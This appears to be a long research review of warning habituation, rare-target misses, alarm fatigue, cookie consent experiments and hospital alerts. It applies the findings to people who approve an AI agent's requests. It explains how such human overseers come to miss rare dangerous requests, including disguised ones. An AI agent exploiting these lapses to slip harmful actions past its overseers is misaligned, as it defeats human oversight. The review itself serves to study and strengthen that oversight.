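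On the first day, participants' eyes paused on a warning 9.1 times on average, and by the fifth day 7.4 times. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), a further analysis of the same data by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, estimated that each repetition within a day reduced the number of pauses by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and about 0.20 for a changing one. Overnight, participants regained an average of 0.37 pauses, roughly half of what they lost over four showings.

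The brain scans also showed recovery at the start of the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth. This might mean rest stops helping after a few days, though the evidence is weak because the study had only 15 people. A direct test of whether recovery shrank from day to day found no evidence of it in the brain data and a borderline result in the eye data.

These participants had nothing to approve or refuse. People also need fewer glances to recognise a picture they remember, so someone who looks less at a familiar warning may still respond to it correctly. Earlier experiments that Vance and colleagues review came closer to measuring a lapse. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialogue box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a 2014 follow-up, the same group varied how often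 the box appeared, and people who saw it more often were about a third as likely to notice the change at once. Because the researchers controlled the frequency, this is direct evidence that the number of requests itself reduces care.

### Three weeks of app permissions

To find out whether people would also act less safely, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students that it had no connection with the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, each student chose three of ten little-known apps, installed them on their own phone and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording audio at any time, and selling browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four, and the instructions said that they might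 lose their course credit if they reviewed too many apps with dangerous permissions.

Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part long enough to be counted. They saw 7,248 permission warnings, of which 2,695 included a forbidden permission. The store randomly assigned 55 students to a warning that always looked the same and 47 to one that changed each time.

| Warning | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
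|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

The experiment makes several other causes of careless approval unlikely. The students knew which permissions to refuse, so the prompts were not opaque. They saw fewer than five warnings a day, too few to exhaust or overload them. More than a third of the warnings were for risky apps, so the students had no reason to think such apps were rare. Even so, the catch rate for the unchanging warning fell by about half a percentage point per warning, a quarter of the decline Turan assumed. The study does not report how often students refused safe apps. If they almost never did, the likelihood ratio of an approval rose from 0.13 to 0.45.

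Another possible explanation is that some students concluded the warnings were empty, because nothing bad ever happened to those who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it was equally true of both groups. That is a good answer for the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, which is about two-thirds of the 32-point fall in the group that saw the unchanging warning. It doesn't explain the 11-point fall in the group that saw changing designs. Those students may have been getting used to them too, learning that the risky apps did no harm, or growing bored with the task.

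Eye-catching design alone does not seem to explain the benefit of the changing warnings, because both groups began at 87%. The designs also did not have to be new each time. In the five-day study, four variations were enough to slow habituation, even though participants saw each one hundreds of times. The app store used 16 variations in sets of four and swapped the set every four days.

Nobody in these studies used changing warnings for longer than three weeks, and the refusal rate with them was already falling. Changing warnings might also work less well if every program adopted them, since people would then see them all day. In their 2017 paper, Vance and colleagues recommended removing routine alerts and saving the changing designs for important ones. They also suggested testing gaps of more than a day between warnings. The app-store results give some support for longer gaps, since the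 odds of refusing a risky app were about twice as high after a break of a day or more, although the estimate is imprecise.

### When dangers are rare

The overseer of an AI agent may review hundreds of requests without seeing a dangerous one. To isolate the effect of rarity, psychologists ask people to search pictures for a target and vary how many of the pictures contain one. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2005. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

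Professionals, too, miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the additions over nine months, so the share of scans showing cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

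The effect may be larger still for the rarest dangers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of an airport-screening game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The table shows all three sets of results.

| Task | How often targets appear | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
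| Laboratory search | 50% | 7% |
| Laboratory search | 10% | 16% |
| Laboratory search | 1% | 30% |
| Mammograms, in the laboratory | 50% | 12% |
| Mammograms, in the clinic | About 1% | 30% |
| Screening game | More than 1% for each kind of item | 8% |
| Screening game | Less than 0.15% for each kind of item | 73% |

Players in the game searched for many kinds of item at once, and how well they spotted each kind depended on how rare that kind was. A user who often refuses an agent's attempts to delete files could therefore still miss a request to upload a password if such requests are very rare. The ultra-rare items may also have been harder to spot because players had little chance to learn what they looked like.

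The mammogram study compares a working clinic with a laboratory, which differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the results, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful with scans they believed came from real patients. The radiologists also flagged 20% of the healthy scans in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. If we treat "normal" as an approval, these figures give a likelihood ratio of 0.38 in the clinic and 0.16 in the laboratory, so a normal result was weaker evidence of health in the clinic, where cancer was rarer.

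Some of this caution about raising an alarm is reasonable. An overseer who wants to keep the average loss as low as possible should refuse a request when

P(evidence | dangerous) / P(evidence | safe) > ((1 − b) / b) × (F / L)

As before, b is the base rate, L is the loss from a dangerous action, and F is the loss from refusing a safe one. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 1 when half of all requests are dangerous and 99 when 1% are. An overseer at the lower base rate should therefore let through many requests that look somewhat suspicious, and will miss more of the dangerous ones by doing so. If a wrong refusal loses one minute and a dangerous action loses four hours, the threshold at a 1% base rate is only 0.41, and the overseer should refuse even some requests that look slightly more like safe ones. With the same losses and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold rises to 4.2.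 Whether a missed danger counts as an error of judgement therefore depends on the size of the two losses as well as on how rare dangers are.

### Stopping early or demanding more evidence

People could miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, or because they see the target but want more evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, helps to separate these possibilities. It divides performance into sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. A stricter criterion produces more misses and fewer false alarms.

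*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

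Someone who gives up sooner will also report fewer targets, so a stricter criterion does not by itself rule out early stopping. People do answer "nothing there" faster when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a related explanation for some tasks: after pressing the same button many times, people press it again out of habit before they have finished looking. In one simple search task, people caught these slips when they could correct their last answer.

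Other results suggest that the problem lies in the decision itself. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) cites an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. Searchers' criterion for saying "yes" loosened, the opposite of what happens when targets are rare, and false alarms rose. But the frequent "yes" answers did not become faster, so a habit of answering quickly can't be the whole explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to make people search more thoroughly. Showing searchers which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at did not help, and making them wait before answering did not eliminate the effect.

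The low-prevalence effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues changed the question and asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target. People often picked the real target. The effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked really was a target. This suggests that people can often find a rare target but then reject it when they have to give a yes-or-no answer, which an approval request also requires.

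The dispute is not settled. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect in dynamic search* (2024), as its title indicates, argues against early stopping as the explanation when displays move. Wolfe's own model includes both a threshold for identifying a target and a threshold for giving up, and their relative importance may well vary with the task. The identification threshold probably matters more for a short command that the overseer can read at a glance, while a long list of file changes gives more opportunity to stop early.

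Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was much larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells, rarity made people stricter only when they received such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more cases as belonging to the rare category. Laboratory figures may therefore overstate the effect for overseers who rarely learn how their decisions turned out. Users of a coding agent get some feedback, since they usually see that nothing broke, but they may not find out about a leaked password for months.

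### False alarms and long watches

Frequent false alarms also make people less likely to respond. In a 1995 study, the psychologist James Bliss, with Richard Gilson and John Deaton, interrupted students with alarms during a demanding task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, a pattern known as probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all or nearly none.

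Matching is usually a poor strategy. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true, the person can't tell which, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). If missing a true alarm would do serious harm, the person should respond to all of them, and matching then misses three-quarters of the real emergencies. If 1% of approval requests were dangerous, an overseer who matched would check about one request in 100 and catch about 1% of the dangerous ones. Bliss and colleagues did not test rates that low, although many hospital alarms are false more often than theirs were.

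Performance can also decline with time on a task, even if the alarms are reliable. Norman Mackworth showed this in 1948, after the British air force had asked why radar operators missed submarines. For two hours, people watched a pointer that moved one step every second. They had to report when it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later one, so most of the decline happened within the first hour.

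Mackworth's result doesn't transfer directly to approval requests. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments come and go, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A watcher whose attention lapses for a moment misses a double jump for good, but an approval request stays on the screen, so an overseer whose mind has wandered can still read it. Mackworth's watchers are more like someone who lets an agent run and watches its actions scroll past, ready to interrupt.

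### Planted cases

All of these experiments could measure misses because the researchers knew where the targets were. Planting known dangerous cases makes it possible to measure misses in real work too, and airports do this routinely. Becker and colleagues describe a system called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

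Planted cases measure the catch rate only for dangers like the planted ones, so the score will be too high if real dangers are harder to recognise. According to a 2015 report by ABC News, undercover US government testers got mock weapons and explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the resulting 95% as a miss rate for baggage screeners. Those testers were trying to deceive the whole checkpoint, including the staff who search passengers, so the figure isn't comparable with a score on projected images. But a test that plants only obvious dangers, such as a command to delete everything, would be a poor measure of how well an overseer handles requests that an attacker has disguised.

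A test that plants dangerous cases also needs harmless ones, because someone who refused everything would otherwise score 100%. Evans and colleagues therefore inserted 50 healthy mammograms along with the 50 that showed cancer. In ordinary approval work, most real requests are safe, so an auditor can estimate the false refusal rate from those.

The number of planted cases limits how precise the result can be. If an overseer catches half of them, the 95% confidence intervals are as follows.

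| Planted cases | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 25 | 37% to 63% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% |

With 20 cases, then, a tester could not tell an overseer who misses most dangers from one who catches most of them. Detecting a decline takes more cases. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 87% to 55%, as happened with the unchanging app warning, a tester needs about 30 planted cases before the fall and 30 after it. For the smaller fall with changing warnings, from 87% to 76%, the tester needs nearly 200 each time. If one request in 100 is planted, collecting 30 cases takes 3,000 requests. Pooling results from several overseers is quicker. Evans and colleagues treated all 14 radiologists as a single observer, and researchers studying Claude Code users pooled the users' answers to a planted dangerous command.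 However, pooled results cannot show which overseer has stopped reading the requests.

### Whether planting improves detection

Planted cases might also make overseers better at catching real dangers, by making danger seem more common. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 increased the detection of rare targets. This remedy used bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. The group later tried a burst with airport screeners. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that the screeners got better at finding banned objects in a set of bags that contained many of them, and that the improvement carried over to the next set, where such objects were rare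 again.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases scattered through the work would do as well as a single burst. Their 102 participants searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 pictures, 10% of which contained one. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 extra pictures among these, all with a T, and showed people where it was after they answered. In the other, the extra pictures came in a single burst in the middle, and half of them had a T. Both versions raised the share of Ts that people found in the original 250 pictures by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

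The benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, people looked for both T and O, and the planted cases helped more with whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that people became quicker to look towards shapes like the planted ones, but they did not inspect more of the picture or become more willing to report a target. A further experiment suggested that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback alone. For approval requests, the narrow benefit implies that practice on planted deletions would do little to help people detect stolen passwords.

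The 50 planted targets also far outnumbered the 25 real ones, raising the share of pictures with a target from 10% to 25%. In a stream of 1,000 requests with 10 dangerous ones, raising the dangerous share to just 10% would take 100 planted cases. Each takes time to read and may interrupt the overseer's other work. A few planted cases a month can help measure a team's catch rate, but they are too few to change how common dangerous requests seem.

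*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Since the comparison was with a second reader, this doesn't show that planted cases are useless. But an organisation that could afford a second overseer for its riskiest requests would have to consider whether planted cases or the second overseer would be the better use of the money.

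### Stakes, expertise and months of use

Random assignment makes the laboratory results persuasive about causes. In the app store experiment, participants were randomly shown the changing warning, so differences in character or workload are unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. Records from real workplaces seldom allow that inference, because the people who receive the most requests usually differ from their colleagues in other ways too.

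Most of the participants, though, were students or other volunteers with little to lose. Expertise seems to offer limited protection. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far rarity shifted their criterion, and the radiologists in the mammogram study had between five and 30 years of experience. The evidence on stakes is more mixed. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation helps. Becker and colleagues found that filming people as they searched raised detection in general but did not reduce the effect of rarity. None of these experiments put a participant's own files or money at risk.

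The largest gap in this evidence is long-term use. The scanner study showed 260 images in less than half an hour a day, yet its pattern of decline resembled that of the app-store experiment, where students saw about five warnings a day. Vance and colleagues take this as a sign that short sessions are a fair guide to slower habituation. Still, three weeks is short compared with the year or more that someone may spend answering an agent's requests. Over that time, the refusal rate could keep falling or level off. It could also recover after the first approval that does real damage, which no student in the app-store experiment experienced.

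## Field experiments on cookie consent banners

The app-store experiment varied how a warning looked but not how often people saw one. The best field test of frequency comes from cookie consent banners, the pop-ups in which a website asks permission to store small files, called cookies, on a visitor's device. Some cookies keep a login or shopping basket working. Others record what the visitor does, so that companies can measure audiences and target advertising. Visitors can typically accept all cookies, reject all but the essential ones, or open a settings menu. EU privacy law requires consent for much of this tracking, so Europeans see banners on many sites. Critics say this causes "consent fatigue", in which people stop considering the question and click whatever makes the banner disappear.

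A cookie banner is a kind of approval request, but it has no right answer that a researcher could check. Someone who accepts every cookie may be careless, or may like personalised adverts. Cookie experiments therefore can't measure a catch rate, but they can show whether people who see more banners answer differently or stop answering.

### Ten minutes or an hour between banners

For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited American adults who agreed to install a browser extension for a week. The extension showed the researchers' own banner in place of the website's, or added one if the site had none. Where it could, it passed the answer on to the site, so the choices had real consequences. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites, including YouTube and Amazon, and answered a banner on each. They then browsed as usual. During that week, banners appeared only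 on sites where the participant had not already answered one, and the extension picked one of six designs at random each time.

The researchers also randomised how often banners could appear. After each banner, a countdown ran for 10 minutes for half of the participants and 60 minutes for the rest. The next banner appeared at the first new site the participant visited after the countdown ended. The 10-minute group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the 60-minute group on 30%. *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, an earlier draft by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), reports that the 10-minute group saw 76% more banners. Participants visited about 53 sites each during the week, so those in the 10-minute group saw roughly 28 banners each and those in the 60-minute group roughly 16.

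The final sample had 260 people in the 10-minute group and 303 in the 60-minute group, who together answered 12,610 banners during the week. Each group kept about 72% of its original participants, so the frequent banners do not seem to have made people drop out. The table shows how the 10-minute group's choices differed from the 60-minute group's, with intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

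| Choice | Difference in the 10-minute group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted all cookies | +0.9 points | −6.4 to +8.2 |
| Rejected all cookies | −0.5 points | −5.2 to +4.2 |
| Closed the banner without choosing | −0.3 points | −6.4 to +5.8 |

All three differences are close to zero, and none is statistically significant. Farronato and colleagues describe the null results as precise and say that they exclude effects greater than 7%. This slightly overstates the precision for acceptance, where the interval extends to 8.2 points. Effects that the data don't exclude could also matter in practice. Participants closed 22% of neutral banners without choosing, and the data are consistent with more frequent banners raising such a figure to nearly 28%. An experiment with this precision would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in closing only if the true difference were at least about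 nine points.

The test also compares only people's choices and doesn't measure how carefully they made them. Someone who always accepts gives the same answer whether or not they read the banner. More banners could therefore have reduced participants' attention without changing their answers, much as attention to security warnings fell well before refusals did.

### Why closing rose during the week

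The share of banners that participants closed without choosing rose by about 1.7 percentage points a day, or roughly 10 points between the first day and the seventh. The paper's figure of 14 points comes from rounding the daily rise to two points and multiplying by seven. Acceptances and rejections each fell by a little under one point a day.

This rise is compatible with the null result because the frequency test compares two groups over the same days. Anything that changes for everyone during the week cancels out in that comparison. Farronato and colleagues consider one such change, waning interest in the study, the most likely explanation for the rise.

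Their follow-up analysis makes that explanation less certain. When they compared each participant's later banners with that person's earlier ones, closing rose by 2.3 points for every ten sites visited, and the number of days in the study no longer made a significant difference. Fatigue would produce a rise with the number of sites. But the researchers did not assign that number at random, and people may visit their regular sites early in the week and unfamiliar ones later. The number of sites also increases with the number of days, so their effects are hard to separate.

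The frequency test could easily have missed fatigue of this size. By the end of the week, the 10-minute group had seen about 12 more banners than the other group, which averages to about six more over the week. If each banner raised closing by 0.23 points, those six would raise it by only 1.4 points for a typical participant. Even a decline as steep as the one for unchanging app warnings, about half a point per warning, would produce an average difference of about three points. Both figures are well inside the interval. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large effect of frequency, but it provides little evidence about a slow one.

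### Whether participants were already used to banners

A defender of the fatigue account could object that these people had stopped paying attention to banners before the week began. If so, a few more banners would change nothing, and the groups would look alike even if earlier repetition had greatly reduced their attention.

The design partly supports this objection. Everyone answered 20 banners on the assigned sites before the frequencies diverged, so the totals by the end of the week were about 48 and 36, a difference of a third instead of 76%. If most of the adaptation happens within the first 20 banners, both groups had already mostly adapted by the time the frequencies diverged. A later version of the paper, Lin (2026), *Designing Consent*, adds that the tendency to close banners levelled off by the end of the third day, when the groups would have differed by only about five banners.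 However, the formula used to estimate when this happened assumes that each extra day matters less than the one before, so some levelling off was bound to appear.

Other evidence suggests that the participants had not stopped paying attention altogether. They lived in the United States, where no federal law requires consent banners, so they had probably seen fewer than Europeans. Their behaviour was still changing, since closing rose by about 10 points during the week. Their answers also depended on the site, which would not happen if they had settled into a single reflex. On the assigned sites, they were about three points more likely to accept cookies if they had heard of the site, and a further seven points if they normally visited it. They accepted less often on adult, political and government sites.

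The objection is therefore only partly right. The participants still had room to change, so the similarity between the groups is some evidence about the effect of banners beyond the first 20, though not about the effect of the first 20 themselves. Because the assigned sites came in random order, comparing people's first banners with their twentieth would help to measure that earlier effect, but Farronato and colleagues do not report that comparison. They do acknowledge that the difference between 30% and 53% of sites may have been too small, and that comparing 30% with 100% would be a stronger test.

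People closed 8% of neutral banners during the assigned visits and 22% during ordinary browsing. Fatigue could explain the increase, because the ordinary browsing always came second, after 20 banners. But people also had something else to do during ordinary browsing, whereas dealing with the banner was part of the task during the assigned visits. The experiment cannot separate these two causes. Competition from another task, unlike fatigue, would affect even the first banner of the day.

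### Design changed more than frequency did

The banner's design made a much clearer difference. The neutral banner gave accepting and rejecting equal prominence, and during ordinary browsing people accepted all cookies in 61% of their answers to it. The table shows the neutral banner's figures and the estimated effects of four other designs. In the remaining answers, people accepted some cookies but not others.

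| Banner during ordinary browsing | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| Reject option hidden in the settings menu | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| Accept option hidden in the settings menu | 18% | 23% | 52% |
| Accept option listed first | 65% | 14% | 18% |
| Accept option first, other options greyed out | 64% | 12% | 20% |

Hiding the option to reject cut rejections by about two-thirds. Listing acceptance first raised the acceptance rate by about four percentage points, and greying out the alternatives had no added effect. The extra click to reach a hidden option took about four seconds, which led many people to give up the answer they would otherwise have chosen.

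In the final survey, 52.2% of participants believed that closing a banner rejected cookies, 21.7% believed that it accepted them, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. American sites usually treat closing as acceptance, so many people who thought they had refused tracking had allowed it. In Europe, according to Farronato and colleagues, the French and Luxembourg data protection authorities treat inaction as refusal, while the Italian and Swedish authorities treat it as indecision. The participants' confusion comes from unclear prompts rather than from fatigue.

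Utz, Degeling and colleagues found similarly large effects of design in three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German online shop, reported in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019). Visitors could ignore the notice and carry on shopping, and were most likely to respond when it appeared in the lower left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when the notice offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Pre-ticked boxes produced far more consent than empty ones. When visitors had to tick the boxes themselves, fewer than one in 1,000 agreed to every kind of third-party tracking.

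The German experiments have two advantages over the American one. The sample was more than a hundred times larger, and visitors did not have to sign up for a study or install anything. But each visitor made a choice about only one shop, and the researchers did not vary how many notices people saw elsewhere. They describe web users as fatigued by privacy notices, but they present this as background rather than a finding.

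The two sets of experiments show that a consent rate is a poor measure of what people want, because a banner's design can produce either almost universal refusal or a clear majority for acceptance. Ginger Zhe Jin, an economist at the University of Maryland, raised a related doubt about the 61% figure when she discussed the American study at the US Federal Trade Commission. She asked whether people accept cookies because they want the benefits or because they fear that a site will work badly if they refuse (Jin, 2026). When participants explained why they had accepted, 38.6% said that they trusted the site, 21.9% that accepting was easier, and 17.6% that it made the site work properly.

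### One choice for the whole browser

Frequent banners take up people's time even if they do not change their choices. Participants made their final click on the neutral banner an average of 7.34 seconds after it appeared, including any delay before they noticed it. At 53 sites a week, that comes to about six and a half minutes, worth roughly $4 at the average American hourly wage of $36.

A person could avoid most of this by setting a standing rule for cookies, a single choice in the browser that applies to every site. Farronato and colleagues estimated the value of such a setting, without testing it, by modeling the choices people made on the banners. They inferred how much people care about cookies from how often they give up their preferred option to avoid an extra click. They then converted that into money, using the time the click takes and each person's income.

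| Arrangement | Estimated benefit per user per week |
|---|---|
| Reject option hidden, closing accepts (common in the US) | $2.03 |
| Neutral banner, closing rejects | $2.58 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts | $2.65 |
| The same, if users know what closing does | $2.89 |
| One browser-level choice | $6.63 |

Only the differences between these figures are meaningful. A browser-level choice is worth about $3.70 a week more than the best banner and $4.60 more than the common American one. Almost all of the gain comes from saved time. People lose the chance to treat sites differently, but that is worth little in the model because acceptance varied far more between people than between sites, with a standard deviation more than five times as large.

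The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Every site visited in a week would otherwise show a banner. In practice, many sites remember an earlier answer, and the extension itself showed banners on only 42% of sites.
- People value the time at the hourly wage that their household income implies, and the annoyance of a banner costs nothing beyond that time.
- Everyone makes the browser-level choice, through a screen that does not steer them.
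- Websites obey the choice and do not find other ways to ask or track. Jin doubts this, because companies turned to new pop-ups and to "fingerprinting", which recognises a device by its technical details, after Apple restricted tracking in apps.
- People avoid a hidden option because of the seconds it takes to reach. If they simply fail to notice it, the model underrates how much they care about cookies compared with their time, and so overstates the gain.

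The conclusion would hold despite fairly large errors in the first two. A browser-level choice would still be better unless people dealt with a banner in less than 0.64 seconds on average or, in Lin's version, valued their time at less than $3.10 an hour. By the same reasoning, the gain would disappear if only about one in eleven visited sites showed a banner each week. The paper also contains an inconsistency, because its description of the model swaps the share of people who believed that closing a banner accepts cookies with the share who believed that it rejects them. If the calculation has the same error, the estimates for banners would change, but the time saved would not.

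People's stated preferences support the estimate. In the original study, 62.4% preferred a browser-level tool and 13.4% preferred to answer each site separately. A follow-up survey in late 2025 added 471 Americans from outside the study and 471 people in the EU. Across all groups, 73.3% rated the browser-level tool better than their favourite banner, and Europeans did not differ significantly from Americans.

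A single setting works well for cookies because the right answer depends mostly on the person choosing. It would work much less well for an AI agent's requests, because the danger depends mostly on the action requested.

### Where European reform stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the cookie rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU privacy, data and AI law (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Article 88b of the proposal would let browsers send the user's choices to websites, which could make many banners unnecessary. Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to delete the article after intensive lobbying.

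The Council removed the Commission's proposed cookie banner fix from its draft on 18 June 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*. In September, 19 digital-rights groups asked lawmakers in an open letter to adopt the proposal. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reported that the groups considered it the only real simplification in the package.

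The Council agreed a negotiating position on 21 October that places no obligation on browsers. Instead, Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, a site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Cookies that measure advertising based on a page's content, or that limit how often someone sees the same advert, would not need consent. People would see fewer banners but would still have to choose separately for each site. If the American results carry over to Europe, people would save some time, but their answers to the remaining banners might not change much.

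None of this is law yet. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reported in late October that Parliament would probably settle its position in February 2027. Earlier that month, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far from agreement.

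## Hospital records of alarms and prescribing alerts

Hospital records bring us closer to a catch rate than cookie consent data do. When a doctor overrides a drug warning, a reviewer can later read the patient's chart and judge whether the warning deserved a response, whereas nobody can check whether a website visitor was right to accept cookies. The records cover two kinds of signal, alarms and prescribing alerts, which writers on "alert fatigue" often treat together.

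A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. The alarm calls a nurse to the bed, but it doesn't block any action, and ignoring it doesn't authorise anything. A prescribing alert appears while a doctor is ordering a drug, for example because the patient is allergic to it. In many systems the doctor must change or confirm the order before continuing, so a prescribing alert is more like an approval request than a bedside alarm is.

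### Bedside alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists compared 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms with the patients' other recorded signals, such as blood pressure, and found that 88.8% were false. Even among 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

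High alarm counts also occur outside rich countries. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less.

To see whether nonactionable alarms slow nurses' responses, a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 children. Half of the sessions took place in intensive care and half on a general ward. An alarm counted as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation at the bedside, or should have. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* reports that 12.9% of alarms about the patient's condition were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward. The team timed how long nurses took to enter or look into the room when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no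 clinician was there.

| Non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

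In intensive care, nurses responded more slowly overall after many needless alarms. On the ward, the typical response was no slower after 80 needless alarms than after a few, but the slowest responses took much longer. The ward pattern looks more like nurses deciding that some alarms could wait than like a general loss of attention.

The nurses may have had good reason to respond more slowly. The study counted earlier alarms from the same child, so a nurse who had answered dozens of them had learned something about that child's monitor, such as that its sensor slipped whenever the child moved. A sicker child or a busier afternoon could also produce both more alarms and slower responses. The study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for any of this, and the researchers described it as preliminary.

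In a larger study on one unit of the same hospital, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours. They found that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable and that the mean response took more than ten minutes. The hospital's own account, CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, gives an average of seven minutes. It also reports that nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, though that average is imprecise because few alarms were actionable. Still, a nurse who responds quickly to actionable alarms and slowly to others is using the alarms well, even though the overall average is slow. Nurses also became slightly slower with each hour of a shift,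 a pattern that fits ordinary tiredness.

In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nurses on a children's ward. The nurses did not respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside the room, mostly because something about the situation reassured them. Only 7% of their responses led to an intervention.

Surveys add little evidence on whether exposure causes lasting fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital and found no significant difference in reported fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

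### Overload and desensitisation in New York clinics

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians dismiss so many alerts. If the cause is overload, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, when the work is more complex, or when more of the alerts are uninformative. If the cause is desensitisation (habituation), a new alert should become less effective over time.

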